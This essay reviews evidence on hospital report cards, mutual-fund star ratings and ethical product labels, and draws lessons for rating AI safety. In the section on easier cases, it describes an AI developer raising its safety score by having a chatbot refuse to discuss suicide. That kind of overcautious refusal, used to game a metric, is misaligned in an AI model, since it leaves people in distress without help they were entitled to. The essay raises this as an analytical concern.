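Patient numbers clearly changed only when a hospital's results were worse than its reputation. The two hospitals with the worst news together lost about 64 patients a year, while hospitals that did better than their reputation had no measurable gain in patients. A good score may therefore help a hospital keep its patients without attracting more.

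Even a large response from patients would give hospitals too little reason to improve. Dranove and Sfekas imagine a hospital that performs 500 operations a year and scores two standard deviations better than its reputation. They calculate that it would gain 70 operations and $1.4 million in profit. If the score reflected a real difference in quality, 14 fewer patients would die, a benefit worth $14 million at a conservative $1 million per life. The calculation is generous to the reports because it assumes that good news attracts patients, which their results don't support.

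Other studies disagree about whether the ratings affected market share. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, by Jha and Epstein, found no change after New York's reports. Mukamel and colleagues found that the ratings influenced surgeons' market shares, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (2005). If only a few hospitals lose patients, and mostly for a year, a study of all hospitals over a longer period could easily miss the loss.

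Patients respond more to information that is easier to find. *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2021) examined bypass operations in Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2017. A better-than-expected death rate in the state's report had no detectable effect on a surgeon's chance of being chosen. An average of at least four stars on the review site Vitals raised that chance by about 22 percent compared with a lower rating.

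*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared the online ratings and risk-adjusted death rates of 614 heart surgeons in five states and found no significant correlation. Li and colleagues found that written reviews were often about a surgeon's manner, waiting times and insurance. Patients can judge these for themselves, unlike a surgeon's death rate.

### Healthier patients got more of the surgery

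Deaths after bypass surgery fell quickly once New York began collecting the data. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hannan and colleagues that the risk-adjusted death rate fell by 41 percent between 1989 and 1992, from 4.17 to 2.45 percent. Providers that started with good, average and poor results all improved.

Surgeons could have achieved some of that by declining risky patients. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Eighty have a 2 percent risk of dying in surgery and 20 have a 10 percent risk, but the official records don't show which are which. If the surgeon operates on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the recorded death rate falls from 3.6 to 2.9 percent. But if those ten have a 20 percent risk of dying without surgery, average deaths among all 100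 patients rise from 3.6 to 4.6.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this by following two groups of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. One group had bypass surgery, and surgeons could influence who was in it. The other had heart attacks. Nearly everyone who survives long enough after a heart attack goes to hospital, so the reports could hardly change who was in that group. The researchers measured how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states:

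| Change in previous year's hospital costs, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% | +8.6% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% | −1.6% |

The average health of heart attack patients changed about equally in states with and without reports, but bypass patients as a group became noticeably healthier in the two states with reports. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that the reports lowered the average illness of bypass patients by 4 to 5 percent on this measure.

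The effects on treatment and health are clearest among the heart attack patients. The reports raised the share who had a bypass within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, and all the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients (those who had been in hospital the year before) waited longer for treatment and had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and they had more repeat heart attacks. Whether more of them died is less certain, because only one of the two main estimates was statistically significant.

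The reports also did some good. In New York and Pennsylvania, more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, and Dranove and colleagues used teaching status as a rough sign of quality. The researchers still concluded that the reports had done more harm than good, at least in the first few years. Hospital costs rose, healthier patients gained little from the extra operations, and sicker patients did worse.

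### Did surgeons really avoid hard cases?

Researchers who found falling death rates see less of a problem. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that New York's 30-day death rate after bypass surgery fell by 0.7 percentage points more than the rate elsewhere, with no sign that the sickest patients did worse. Dranove and colleagues reproduced that pattern when they looked only at people who had the operation. But this comparison leaves out people whom surgeons turned away, so it can't show whether they were harmed.

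The decline may also have had other causes. Ghali and colleagues (1997) found that the decline in New York from 1990 to 1992 did not differ significantly from the decline in Massachusetts, which had no reports.

Surgeons themselves said they avoided risky patients. In a Pennsylvania survey by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 63 percent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients. In another survey, which Leivaditis and colleagues describe, 66 percent of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to accept a high-risk bypass patient than an equally risky patient with a torn aorta, whose result the state would not publish. But many doctors disliked the reports and may have exaggerated the harm.

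The evidence on how hospitals responded is more mixed. Cutler and colleagues found no fall in high-risk operations at the hospitals New York had flagged, even though these hospitals had the strongest reason to avoid such operations. This doesn't directly contradict Dranove and colleagues, because surgeons across the state could have become more selective, even at hospitals with good ratings. Cutler and colleagues also classified patients by their recorded risks, but a surgeon who wanted a better score would avoid patients with unrecorded risks.

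The evidence that surgeons avoided some risky patients is fairly strong, since surgeons' accounts in each state agree with the comparison between states. The evidence from Pennsylvania is harder to interpret, because experts told a later researcher that the state's early reports had not circulated widely. Some places have since stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood. Leivaditis and colleagues report that doctors there became less reluctant to treat risky patients.

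Hospitals can also improve their scores by recording more of their patients' illnesses. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that New York hospitals recorded some risk factors, such as chronic lung disease, much more often after the reporting system began. If hospital B in the earlier example did this and its expected deaths rose from 8 to 10, its risk-adjusted death rate would fall from 3.75 to 3 percent without any change in care. Some of the new entries were probably accurate diagnoses that hospitals had previously left out. But even accurate entries make patients look sicker than those of earlier years, which exaggerates the improvement in risk-adjusted death rates over time.

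### Surgeons compared themselves with their peers

Some of the improvement was probably real, even though few patients read the reports. After New York flagged a hospital for high mortality, its risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points within a year, from an average of 3.8 percent before the flag, according to Cutler and colleagues. Part of that drop may be chance, because a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad year. Jha and Epstein also found that surgeons with the worst death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report, which can make surgery safer even if no patient chooses differently.

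*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) examines whether surgeons improved to win business or because they cared how they compared with other surgeons. It studies Pennsylvania's report of May 1998, the first to circulate widely. Surgeons already knew how many of their patients had died, but not how many would have died with an average surgeon. A surgeon with a 3 percent death rate might have blamed difficult cases, then learned from the report that the cases were easy and the adjusted rate was 5 percent.

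Kolstad used the gap between the two rates to measure how much a surgeon had learned. Surgeons with larger gaps did not gain or lose noticeably more patients than others, but they improved more. Those who learned they were much worse than they had thought cut their patients' death rates by about 0.6 percentage points more than surgeons who had learned nothing new, after correcting for the tendency of very bad results to improve by chance. Without this correction, the difference was about 2.5 points, so much of the apparent effect was probably chance.

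Kolstad estimated the role of money by modelling how many patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose because of the report. The prospect of gaining or losing patients lowered the state's average death rate of 3.42 percent by 0.12 percentage points. What surgeons learned about their own performance lowered it by 0.45 points, about four times as much. Surgeons who learned more did not switch to healthier patients, as far as the recorded risk factors show.

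Kolstad attributes the larger effect to surgeons' desire to perform well, but his data can't distinguish this from other explanations. Hospital managers may have put pressure on surgeons with poor results. Some surgeons may have discovered a problem they would have wanted to fix anyway. One New York hospital already reviewed its deaths carefully, but the state's report showed that its patients were less ill than it had assumed. The hospital investigated, changed its practices and improved.

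If surgeons respond mainly to comparison with their peers, a detailed private report might lead to much of the same improvement as a public one, while giving them less reason to turn patients away. AI developers may also care how their grades compare with their rivals', whether or not customers do.

### Easier cases, better scores

An AI developer could also raise its safety score by choosing easier cases. Suppose a rater counted serious failures per million conversations. A company whose chatbot talks to people in distress would probably score worse than one whose chatbot writes advertisements, even if the first company's model were safer. The first company could improve its score by having its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide, but the people who most needed a careful answer would then have to look elsewhere.

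Risk adjustment would help only if the rater knew how difficult each company's conversations were, and the company would know far more about that than the rater. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospital reports should cover everyone with an illness, including patients who never have the operation. For AI, a rater could give every model the same difficult requests and count unnecessary refusals as failures.

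## Why do investors follow star ratings that predict little?

Investors have moved hundreds of billions of dollars into highly rated mutual funds, although the ratings mostly summarise past returns. Few heart patients, by contrast, used ratings that could have helped them survive. A mutual fund pools many people's money and invests it, usually in shares or bonds, for a yearly fee. Morningstar, an American research company, has rated funds from one to five stars since 1985.

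### How a fund gets its stars

Morningstar (2023) compares each fund only with others in its category, such as funds that buy shares in large, fast-growing American companies. It takes the fund's monthly returns after fees, measures how far they exceeded the return on a safe investment, and penalises the fund if they varied a lot. If r is the return above the safe rate in each month, the yearly score is:

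risk-adjusted return = [average of (1 + r)⁻²]⁻⁶ − 1

Suppose one fund beats the safe rate by 2 percent every month. Another beats it by 8 percent in a third of months, beats it by 2 percent in another third, and falls 4 percent short in the rest. Both beat the safe rate by an average of 2 percent a month, but the steady fund scores 26.8 percent and the volatile one 21.7 percent.

Morningstar gives five stars to the top 10 percent of funds in a category, four to the next 22.5 percent, three to the middle 35 percent, two to the next 22.5 percent and one to the bottom 10 percent. These shares are fixed, so some funds get five stars even in a category where every fund lost money.

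A fund needs three years of returns to get a rating. Once it has ten years, its ten-year rating counts for 50 percent of the overall rating, its five-year rating for 30 percent and its three-year rating for 20 percent. All three periods include the most recent three years, so those years account for roughly half the overall rating (0.5 × 3/10 + 0.3 × 3/5 + 0.2 = 0.53).

Morningstar's star ratings are not forecasts. The company calls them a "report card" and a starting point for research, and its British site warns investors not to treat them as recommendations to buy or sell.

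### Money follows the star

Funds with good returns would attract money even without stars, because investors can see the returns. Del Guercio and Tkac (2008), in *Star Power*, separated the effect of stars from the effect of returns by studying more than 10,000 rating changes. They compared the money each fund received with what they would have expected if its rating had stayed the same.

*Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* (Huang, Li and Weng, 2020) summarises evidence that funds that rose from four stars to five received 53 to 61 percent more money than expected. Funds that moved up the ranking without gaining a star received no significant extra money. Downgrades cost funds money, some of it in the same month.

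Don Phillips, a managing director of Morningstar, called the link between stars and the money funds attract "more of a correlation than a causation", according to Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*, because the stars reflect what investors already look for. That could explain why good funds attract money, but not why a fund attracts more when it gains a star and no more when it rises in the ranking without gaining one.

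Reuter and Zitzewitz (2021), in *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, provide further evidence against his view. They compared funds just above and just below the rating cut-offs, where a tiny difference in returns decides whether a fund gets four stars or five. The funds with the extra star grew significantly larger.

### Stars against models of risk

In theory, investors should care why a fund did well. A fund that holds risky shares will usually beat the market when prices rise and do worse when they fall, even if its manager has no skill. The standard way to correct for this is the capital asset pricing model (CAPM). Suppose the market beats the safe rate by 10 percentage points, and a fund usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. The model predicts that the fund will beat the safe rate by 12 points. If the fund beats it by 13, the extra point is the fund's alpha,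 which may reflect skill.

Two studies in 2016, one by Barber, Huang and Odean and the other by Berk and van Binsbergen, concluded that investors behave as if they make this correction. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, tested that conclusion on 3,432 American share funds. Each month they took the five-star funds and an equal number of funds that ranked highest on other measures:

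| Measure used to pick the top funds | Share with more money coming in than going out | Average net inflow per fund each month |
|---|---|---|
| Morningstar stars | 67.3% | $37.3 million |
| Past returns without any correction | 61.7% | $18.8 million |
| CAPM alpha | 60.3% | $18.0 million |
| Alpha from a more detailed, four-factor model | 57.5% | $14.8 million |

Five-star funds took in $656 billion between 1997 and 2011, about twice as much as the top funds on any other measure.

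Ben-David and colleagues also explain why one of the 2016 studies reached a different conclusion. They applied that study's method to simulated investors who ignored market risk completely, and the results still suggested that these investors corrected for it. The part of returns that comes from the market differs most between funds after the market has moved sharply, which is also when investors respond least to past returns of any kind. When the study's method is used, this coincidence looks like a correction for market risk.

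The version published in 2022 puts more emphasis on investors simply chasing past performance than on the stars. It found the same behaviour among investors in index funds, which copy a market index. Eller College of Management's *Why Do Mutual Fund Investors Do What They Do?* (2021) reports that the pattern there was about as strong. An index fund's manager doesn't try to pick winning shares, so these investors can hardly have been looking for skill.

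### The new method of 2002

Investors who follow the stars could still be acting sensibly if they relied on Morningstar to make the corrections for them. Researchers were able to test this because Morningstar changed its method.

Until June 2002, Morningstar ranked all American share funds together. It then began ranking them within nine styles, based on the size of the companies they invested in (small, medium or large) and whether they focused on cheap shares ("value"), fast-growing companies ("growth") or a mixture.

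Suppose value funds return 12 percent on average and growth funds 4 percent. The old method would rank a value fund that returned 10 percent above a growth fund that returned 7 percent. The new method could give the growth fund more stars on those same returns, because the growth fund beat its group's average and the value fund did not.

About 11 percent of funds change rating in a typical month, but 54 percent did in June 2002, when a new rating method began correcting for style. The stars explained almost as much of the variation in funds' inflows before the change (4.2 percent) as after it (4.5 percent), although investors who wanted that correction should have paid less attention to the stars before it. In the three months before the change, investors also favoured funds that rated highly under the old method over those that would rate highly under the new one.

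The new method quickly changed which styles received money. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*, compared the style whose ratings had recently risen most with the one whose ratings had fallen most. Under the old method, the style with rising ratings had higher net inflows over the following year, by about 15 percent of fund assets. The gap disappeared under the new method.

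Morningstar changed its method after technology shares crashed and managers of growth funds complained that their ratings had fallen for reasons beyond their control. The crash could also have changed investors' behaviour. But investors kept following the stars through both the crash and the change of method, and the gap between styles closed as soon as the new ratings came out, so the new method is the more likely cause.

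Star ratings were based on past returns, but an upgrade could also raise a fund's later returns. When upgraded funds received new money, they bought more of the shares they already owned, which pushed up the prices. Shares held by the most upgraded funds outperformed those held by the most downgraded by about 20 percent over the next 12 to 18 months. The difference later reversed, so late investors risked buying at inflated prices.

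### Do five-star funds do better later?

Luck alone can produce a five-star fund, because a tenth of funds always get five stars. If 1,000 managers picked shares at random, 100 would still get the top rating, and on average those 100 would do no better than the others in the next period. Some ratings are also short-lived. Ben-David and colleagues found that about 40 percent of rating changes, excluding those in June 2002, reversed within two months.

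The stars do have some predictive value, especially at the bottom of the scale. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Blake and Morey (2000) in which low-rated funds went on to perform poorly. Morningstar (2022) reports that higher-rated funds were two to three times as likely as lower-rated ones to beat their category's average return, and that many lower-rated funds closed.

Morningstar's figures are less impressive than they sound. If 20 percent of low-rated funds and 50 percent of high-rated funds beat their category's average, a high-rated fund would be two and a half times as likely to do so, but its buyer would still have only an even chance. A fund can also beat its category's average and still do worse than a cheap index fund.

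Fees could explain some of the stars' predictive value. Morningstar ranks funds on their returns after fees, and it separately rates versions of the same fund that charge different amounts. Suppose two versions hold the same shares and earn 7 percent a year before fees, but one charges 0.2 percent and the other 1.2 percent. Over ten years, $10,000 would grow to about $19,300 in the first and $17,600 in the second.

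If the same manager runs two versions of a fund, the one with the lower fee might earn an extra star, and it would keep its advantage for as long as its fee stayed lower. The stars could therefore predict returns to some extent even if they contained no information about the manager's skill. An investor could get the same information from the fee.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, in which following the stars can be rational. In their model, a fund can pay for research that gives it an advantage, but the advantage fades. Investors can't see whether a fund currently has one, so they judge by its past results. Under certain conditions, funds end up with only a few levels of reputation, much like stars. It is then rational for investors to put sharply more money into a fund when it reaches the next level, even though the star itself adds no new information.

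The model could explain the jumps, but it fits the events of 2002 less well. Before that year's change, investors followed high ratings even when the ratings mainly reflected how well a fund's investment style had done. The stars seem more useful for avoiding bad funds than for finding skilled managers.

### Globes for sustainability

Morningstar began rating funds on sustainability in March 2016, giving roughly 20,000 funds between one and five globes each. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, notes that the underlying data on companies' environmental and social records already existed. The launch made a fund's sustainability much easier to see without changing what the fund owned.

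Hartzmark and Sussman's *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019) estimated that funds in the high category gained more than $24 billion as a result, while funds in the low category lost more than $12 billion. Together, these amounts were less than half a percent of the roughly $8 trillion market, but a larger share of the money in those two categories. An earlier version of the paper reported that investors ignored the middle categories and the details behind the ratings.

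In experiments, people expected more sustainable funds to earn higher returns, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that such funds did. Some of the money may therefore have come from people who hoped to get richer, so it isn't clear evidence that investors will pay for a quality that benefits other people. The estimates also measure how investors reacted to a new rating, and that reaction could fade as the novelty wears off or as people learn that the globes don't predict returns.

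### Why the stars are so influential

Investors see the stars while choosing a fund. Financial advisers, brokers and retirement plans often show them, fund companies advertise them, and Morningstar publishes them free online, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (2019). By December 2017, Morningstar counted 11.9 million individual investors and 255,000 financial advisers as subscribers.

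The stars are also much simpler than alternatives such as a fund's alpha, which few people could work out. Fund companies don't make that calculation easier. An analysis of advertisements in a leading personal finance magazine found that the ads never reported how strongly a fund moved with the market.

Fund ratings are also easy to act on. Someone saving for retirement can often put next month's contribution into a different fund without selling the old one. By contrast, a heart patient who wants a better surgeon may have to travel further and persuade a cardiologist to agree.

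Ben-David and colleagues suggest that investors trust Morningstar as an independent expert and follow its ratings without understanding the method. Morningstar could therefore redirect money by changing its ratings in 2002, without persuading investors that style mattered. But investors had followed the old ratings just as readily, even though these often rewarded managers whose style happened to be doing well.

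If an AI safety score shifted sales, that would not show that the models with high scores were safer. Fund investors can compare a fund's stars with its later returns, but AI customers usually have no similar way to check a model's alignment. A popular but mistaken rating could therefore mislead them for years.

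## Can a label sell a quality that buyers cannot check?

Buyers cannot tell how much a farmer earned by tasting the coffee, or whether an egg is organic by looking at it. Fair trade and organic farming are credence attributes, meaning qualities that buyers cannot check even after using the product, so buyers have to trust whoever certifies them. Alignment is mostly a credence attribute too.

### How certification works

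A certification scheme needs a written standard, an inspection, a mark that only approved sellers may use, and a sanction for sellers who break the rules. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira describe how the Fair Trade scheme meets these needs in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. Its standard guarantees farmers a minimum price plus a premium, which was 20 cents a pound for coffee at the time. It also bans forced and child labour and requires importers to sign contracts of at least a year. The non-profit organisations that run the scheme inspect farms, examine contracts and track the goods through the supply chain. They license the logo only to traders who meet every standard, so a trader who breaks the rules risks losing it.

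The logo gives shoppers something to look for on the packet, but it is only as reliable as the inspection.

The American dolphin-safe label for canned tuna originally required strict inspection. In the eastern Pacific, large tuna often swim with dolphins, so fishing crews looked for dolphins and drew their nets around both. *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?* (Teisl, Roe and Hicks, 2002) explains that under a 1990 law, canners could call tuna dolphin-safe only if an observer on the boat confirmed that the crew had not used dolphins to catch tuna at any point in the trip, so one violation disqualified the whole catch.

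When an observer joins every fishing trip, it doesn't matter whether the crew would have behaved worse alone. Someone who tests an AI model sees only a sample of its behaviour and has to assume that the rest is similar. The closest equivalent to the observer would be monitoring the model throughout its real use, though a subtle lie is harder to recognise than a dolphin in a net.

### Fair Trade coffee in 26 shops

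Hainmueller and colleagues ran two experiments in 2008 and 2009 in 26 shops of an American grocery chain. They used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. In the first experiment, half the shops put a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks, while the others used a label of the same size showing only the supplier's brand. The shops then swapped labels for another four weeks. Both coffees were Fair Trade certified throughout, so only the labels changed.

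In the second experiment, all the bins had a Fair Trade label, but half the shops at a time raised the price by $1 a pound. The labels in those shops read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" so that shoppers would connect the extra dollar with the farmers.

| | French Roast | Coffee Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales with the Fair Trade label, same price | +8% | +13% |
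| Change in sales when the price rose by $1 | +2% | −30% |

Together, the two coffees sold about 10 percent more with the label (roughly 3 to 19 percent, based on the standard error). The true effect may be somewhat larger, because a small Fair Trade logo had previously appeared on the French Roast bins and some regular customers may have remembered it.

Customers responded differently to the price increase. French Roast sales did not fall noticeably, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of about 13 percent. Past promotions suggested that an 8 percent price rise would normally cut sales by about a third. That comparison may exaggerate the label's effect, since people stock up during short promotions, but the gap is large.

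Coffee Blend's sales fell by nearly a third, about as much as past promotions would have predicted for a coffee with no label. It had been one of the two cheapest coffees in the bins. Sales of the other, still at $10.99, rose about 16 percent, though that increase could be due to chance. People who had chosen their coffee because it was cheap apparently would not pay more for Fair Trade.

Before the experiment, the chain did not charge extra for Fair Trade coffee. It could afford this because a 20-cent premium is less than 2 percent of the price of a $12 coffee. Ethical labels are much easier to sell when the quality they certify costs so little.

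Some of the extra sales replaced sales of other coffees in the same shops. Sales of a darker French Roast without the label fell by 9 percent, and total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. A label can therefore be worth a lot to the producer who has it even if it does little for the shop.

Labels have also increased sales of other goods. In *Buying Green*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) tested labels on jeans in several hundred Gap shops and found that those about a programme to reduce water pollution from laundering the denim substantially raised sales among women. In *Is There Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards?*, Hiscox and Smyth found that a label about working conditions substantially raised sales of towels and candles in a New York shop. That result is less reliable because, as Hainmueller and colleagues point out, the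 design could not separate the label's effect from other differences between products or over time.

### Dolphin-safe tuna

The three largest American tuna canners announced in April 1990 that they would sell only dolphin-safe tuna, after television showed dolphins dying in tuna nets and campaigners called for a boycott. Teisl and colleagues used monthly supermarket sales from 1988 to 1995 to estimate how the dolphin-safe label affected tuna's share of spending on canned fish, canned meat and luncheon meat.

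They estimated that the label raised that share by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points once most shoppers knew about it. Their figures imply that tuna made up about 19 percent of the spending, so tuna sales rose by roughly 4 to 5 percent. Tuna had lost about 0.7 points in the three months after the television footage, so the label may mainly have brought back customers the scandal had driven away.

This evidence is weaker than the coffee experiment. Almost all tuna became dolphin-safe at once, leaving no unlabelled tuna to compare it with. Shoppers may have responded to news that the canners had changed their fishing, which they would have heard without any label. The result also depends on how quickly the researchers assumed knowledge of the label spread. They chose an S-shaped curve over 18 months for this spread because it fitted best, but the effect was not significant with one of the alternatives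 they tried.

Teisl and colleagues also estimated that by September 1995 the label was worth between half a cent and 1.3 cents a month to the average household, or at most 16 cents a year. Their method understates the true value, but people didn't need to care much about dolphins for the canners to change. The canners acted before most of the measured response from shoppers, probably because they feared a boycott.

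Laws also accounted for much of the decline in dolphin deaths. The US tuna fleet killed an average of more than 100,000 dolphins a year between 1960 and 1972. Deaths from tuna fishing had fallen to 25,000 by 1991 and later fell below 5,000. American law had required measures to protect dolphins since the 1970s, and the US also banned imports from fleets that killed too many. The USDA Economic Research Service concludes from the case that labelling alone may not achieve environmental goals.

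### What people say and what they buy

Far more people say they would pay for ethical goods than buy them. In a 1999 American poll that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, 76 percent said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if someone certified that it did not come from a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey, more than 75 percent of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, and more than half said they would pay a dollar or more.

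Fair Trade coffee had only slightly more than 3 percent of the American retail coffee market by 2009, though it had close to 20 percent of the speciality market. Americans spent less than $5 per person on all Fair Trade goods in 2011. Sales grew by almost 40 percent a year between 1999 and 2008, but from a tiny base.

One reason for the gap is that people can say yes to an interviewer without spending any money, and yes sounds better than no. But market share is not a fair test of what people said, because survey respondents compare two coffees that differ only in certification, while a shopper may not notice the logo, may prefer another coffee, or may use a shop that doesn't stock Fair Trade coffee.

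The coffee experiment is a better test. French Roast buyers kept buying when the price rose by a dollar, which is roughly what people had promised in the survey. But a dollar was only 8 percent of the price of their coffee, compared with about 32 percent of the average price at the time of the survey, and these buyers had already chosen a fairly expensive coffee. Similarly, a survey in which most people say they would pay more for safe AI would be weak evidence of how many would do so, especially if the safer product cost much more.

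### How labels lose their value

Bad labels can make a good one lose its value. Suppose shoppers would pay 60 cents more for a packet with a reliable label, and the label costs an honest seller 40 cents per packet. If half the labels are worthless and shoppers can't tell which, they will pay only about 30 cents extra for any of them. The honest seller then loses 10 cents by labeling a packet, while a seller with a free, worthless label gains 30 cents.

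European shoppers face much the same problem with environmental labels. The EU has 230 of them, and almost half have very weak verification or none, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*. The bureau, a network of campaign groups, adds that three in four products carry a green claim and that more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. Most consumers feel unable to tell which claims to believe.

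A label can also stay the same while its standard gets weaker. In the late 1990s Congress changed the definition of dolphin-safe so that crews could surround dolphins with their nets as long as they killed none. The new rule also applied to each cast of the net separately, so one violation no longer disqualified the whole trip. A shopper would have seen the same words on the can. Cezar's *Politics of Dolphin-Safe Tuna in the United States* describes how the US later partly reversed the change.

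Some sellers call a product "eco-friendly" without certification. Since 27 September 2026, an EU directive has restricted such claims. A company may not use general terms like "green" unless the whole product is better for the environment than conventional ones and a trustworthy scheme has certified it. It also may not base a "climate neutral" claim on having paid to reduce emissions elsewhere. Sustainability labels must be based on a certification scheme with independent checks.

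Enforcement has started slowly. A directive generally binds companies only once a country has written it into national law, and the deadline for that was 27 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives* reports that 20 of the 27 member states missed it. When the rules took effect in September, the European Environmental Bureau complained that too many countries were still late. In Germany, where national rules are in place, the campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe plans to keep checking products and to take legal action over violations, according to its *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing*.

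The directive was planned as half of a larger plan. Gros (2026) reports in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that the other half did not survive, which leaves companies with no clear way to prove a claim. A similar rule for AI could stop developers from calling a model "safe" or "responsible" without an independent check. But developers would also have no clear way to prove such claims, because nobody can yet reliably check a model's alignment.

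### Why people pay

People buy certified goods for their own health, for the taste, to satisfy their conscience, or to look good to others. Organic food can appeal to all four motives, so strong sales of it are weak evidence of how much shoppers care about anyone else.

Fair Trade coffee and dolphin-safe tuna are more informative examples. Few guests see the label on a coffee bin or a can of tuna, so a wish to impress others can't explain much of the buying. Boats that stopped following dolphins caught smaller fish that were less suitable for canning, so taste should have put people off dolphin-safe tuna. Conscience is the most likely motive for much of this buying, although Hainmueller and colleagues did not design their experiments to separate motives, and some shoppers may assume that Fair Trade coffee tastes better.

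The nearest equivalent to health for an AI label is protection of the customer's own files, money and data, which is probably the strongest motive it could appeal to. The equivalent of taste is how well the product works. Some customers may take a safety label as a sign of reliability, while others may expect a chatbot that refuses too much.

Being able to show a safety label to others matters little to someone who uses a chatbot alone at home. It matters more to a company, which can show clients and regulators that it chose a certified supplier.

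Conscience may be a weaker reason to pay extra for AI than for coffee. Each pound of Fair Trade coffee sends money to farmers, no matter what other shoppers buy. Someone who pays extra for a better-aligned model can't identify anyone who benefits from that purchase.

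## Will buyers pay for safety that protects other people?

An AI system can harm people who never bought it, such as the victim of a fraud that someone planned with a chatbot's help. Economists call this external harm. A self-interested buyer will pay to remove only the part of a product's expected harm that falls on them, and a more accurate rating doesn't make that part larger.

Suppose a year's use of an AI system causes $100 of expected harm, of which $2 falls on the customer and $98 on strangers. A rival system causes no harm and costs $10 more. Switching would save $90 overall, but a self-interested customer would pay at most $2 extra. Even if everyone read and believed a perfect safety rating, the safer system would still cost $8 more than this customer would pay.

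Customers who care about strangers may pay more. If θ is the weight they give to a stranger's loss compared with their own, then:

willingness to pay = own harm + θ × harm to others

A customer will pay the extra $10 if 2 + 98θ is at least 10, so θ has to be at least about 0.08. That means the customer must mind a stranger losing a dollar at least as much as losing about 8 cents of their own.

### One purchase in a large market

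Customers would be among the victims of an AI catastrophe, but each has little selfish reason to pay to prevent one, because a single purchase barely changes the odds. Suppose an AI system has 100 million customers and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing them all, and that each would pay $10,000 a year to remove that risk. If the risk falls in proportion to the number of customers who switch to a safer system, one person's switch lowers it by 1 in 100 billion, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to that person.

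*Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) reaches the same conclusion in a general model, where a buyer's private reason to reduce a shared harm disappears as the market grows.

They also show that buyers who care about others have less effect than they might expect. Anyone who buys less of a harmful product slightly lowers its price, and other people then buy more of it. If a $1 fall in price would make sellers cut output by three units and other buyers buy one more, giving up one unit reduces total sales by 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75 units.

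A careful buyer can have no effect. If clean and dirty versions of a product sell at the same price, the careful buyer may take a clean one that someone else would have bought, and that person then buys a dirty one. This should matter less for AI as long as the safer developer can easily serve more customers. But if the developer lacks the computing power to do so, a new customer who cares about safety may displace one who doesn't.

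### Paying to spare a stranger

In 2015 Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao published an experiment in which buyers could pay to protect someone else. *Public Discourse and Socially Responsible Market Behavior* (Bartling, Valero and colleagues, 2022) repeated it with the same design. Each market had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, and ran for 24 rounds, with points that were worth real money. Sellers offered either a harmful product, which cost them nothing to make, or a harmless one, which cost 10 points. Both were worth 50 points to a buyer. Whenever someone bought the harmful product, a bystander lost 60 points.

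If everyone had been selfish, nobody would have bought the harmless product. In the 2015 experiments, that product had 44 and 48 percent of the market in two Swiss studies and 16 percent in China. The later study found almost the same shares.

If sellers passed on the full 10 points of extra cost, buyers of the harmless product must have weighed a stranger's loss at least a sixth as heavily as their own (10/60). The AI example requires only about half that weight, so many of these buyers should also be willing to pay the extra $10 for the safer system.

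But the laboratory conditions made it easy for buyers to care about harm to others. Buyers knew exactly which product would harm another participant and by how much, and the harm was certain. Someone choosing an AI system faces a small chance of harming a person they will never hear about.

Some of these differences may matter less than they seem. *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets* (Bartling, Valero and Weber, 2019) compared harm to one person with harm spread over many. Spreading the harm made only a slight difference, according to FORRT's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, which records replications of the 2015 study. In two of the 2022 experiments, the harmful product reduced donations to a tree-planting charity instead of a bystander's earnings, and many buyers still avoided it.

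Repetition may matter more. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir concluded from a different experiment that repeated play, rather than trading in a market, made people behave less morally. In the Chinese markets without discussion, the harmless product's share also fell by about 0.4 percentage points a round. People renew AI subscriptions every month, so their early good intentions might fade.

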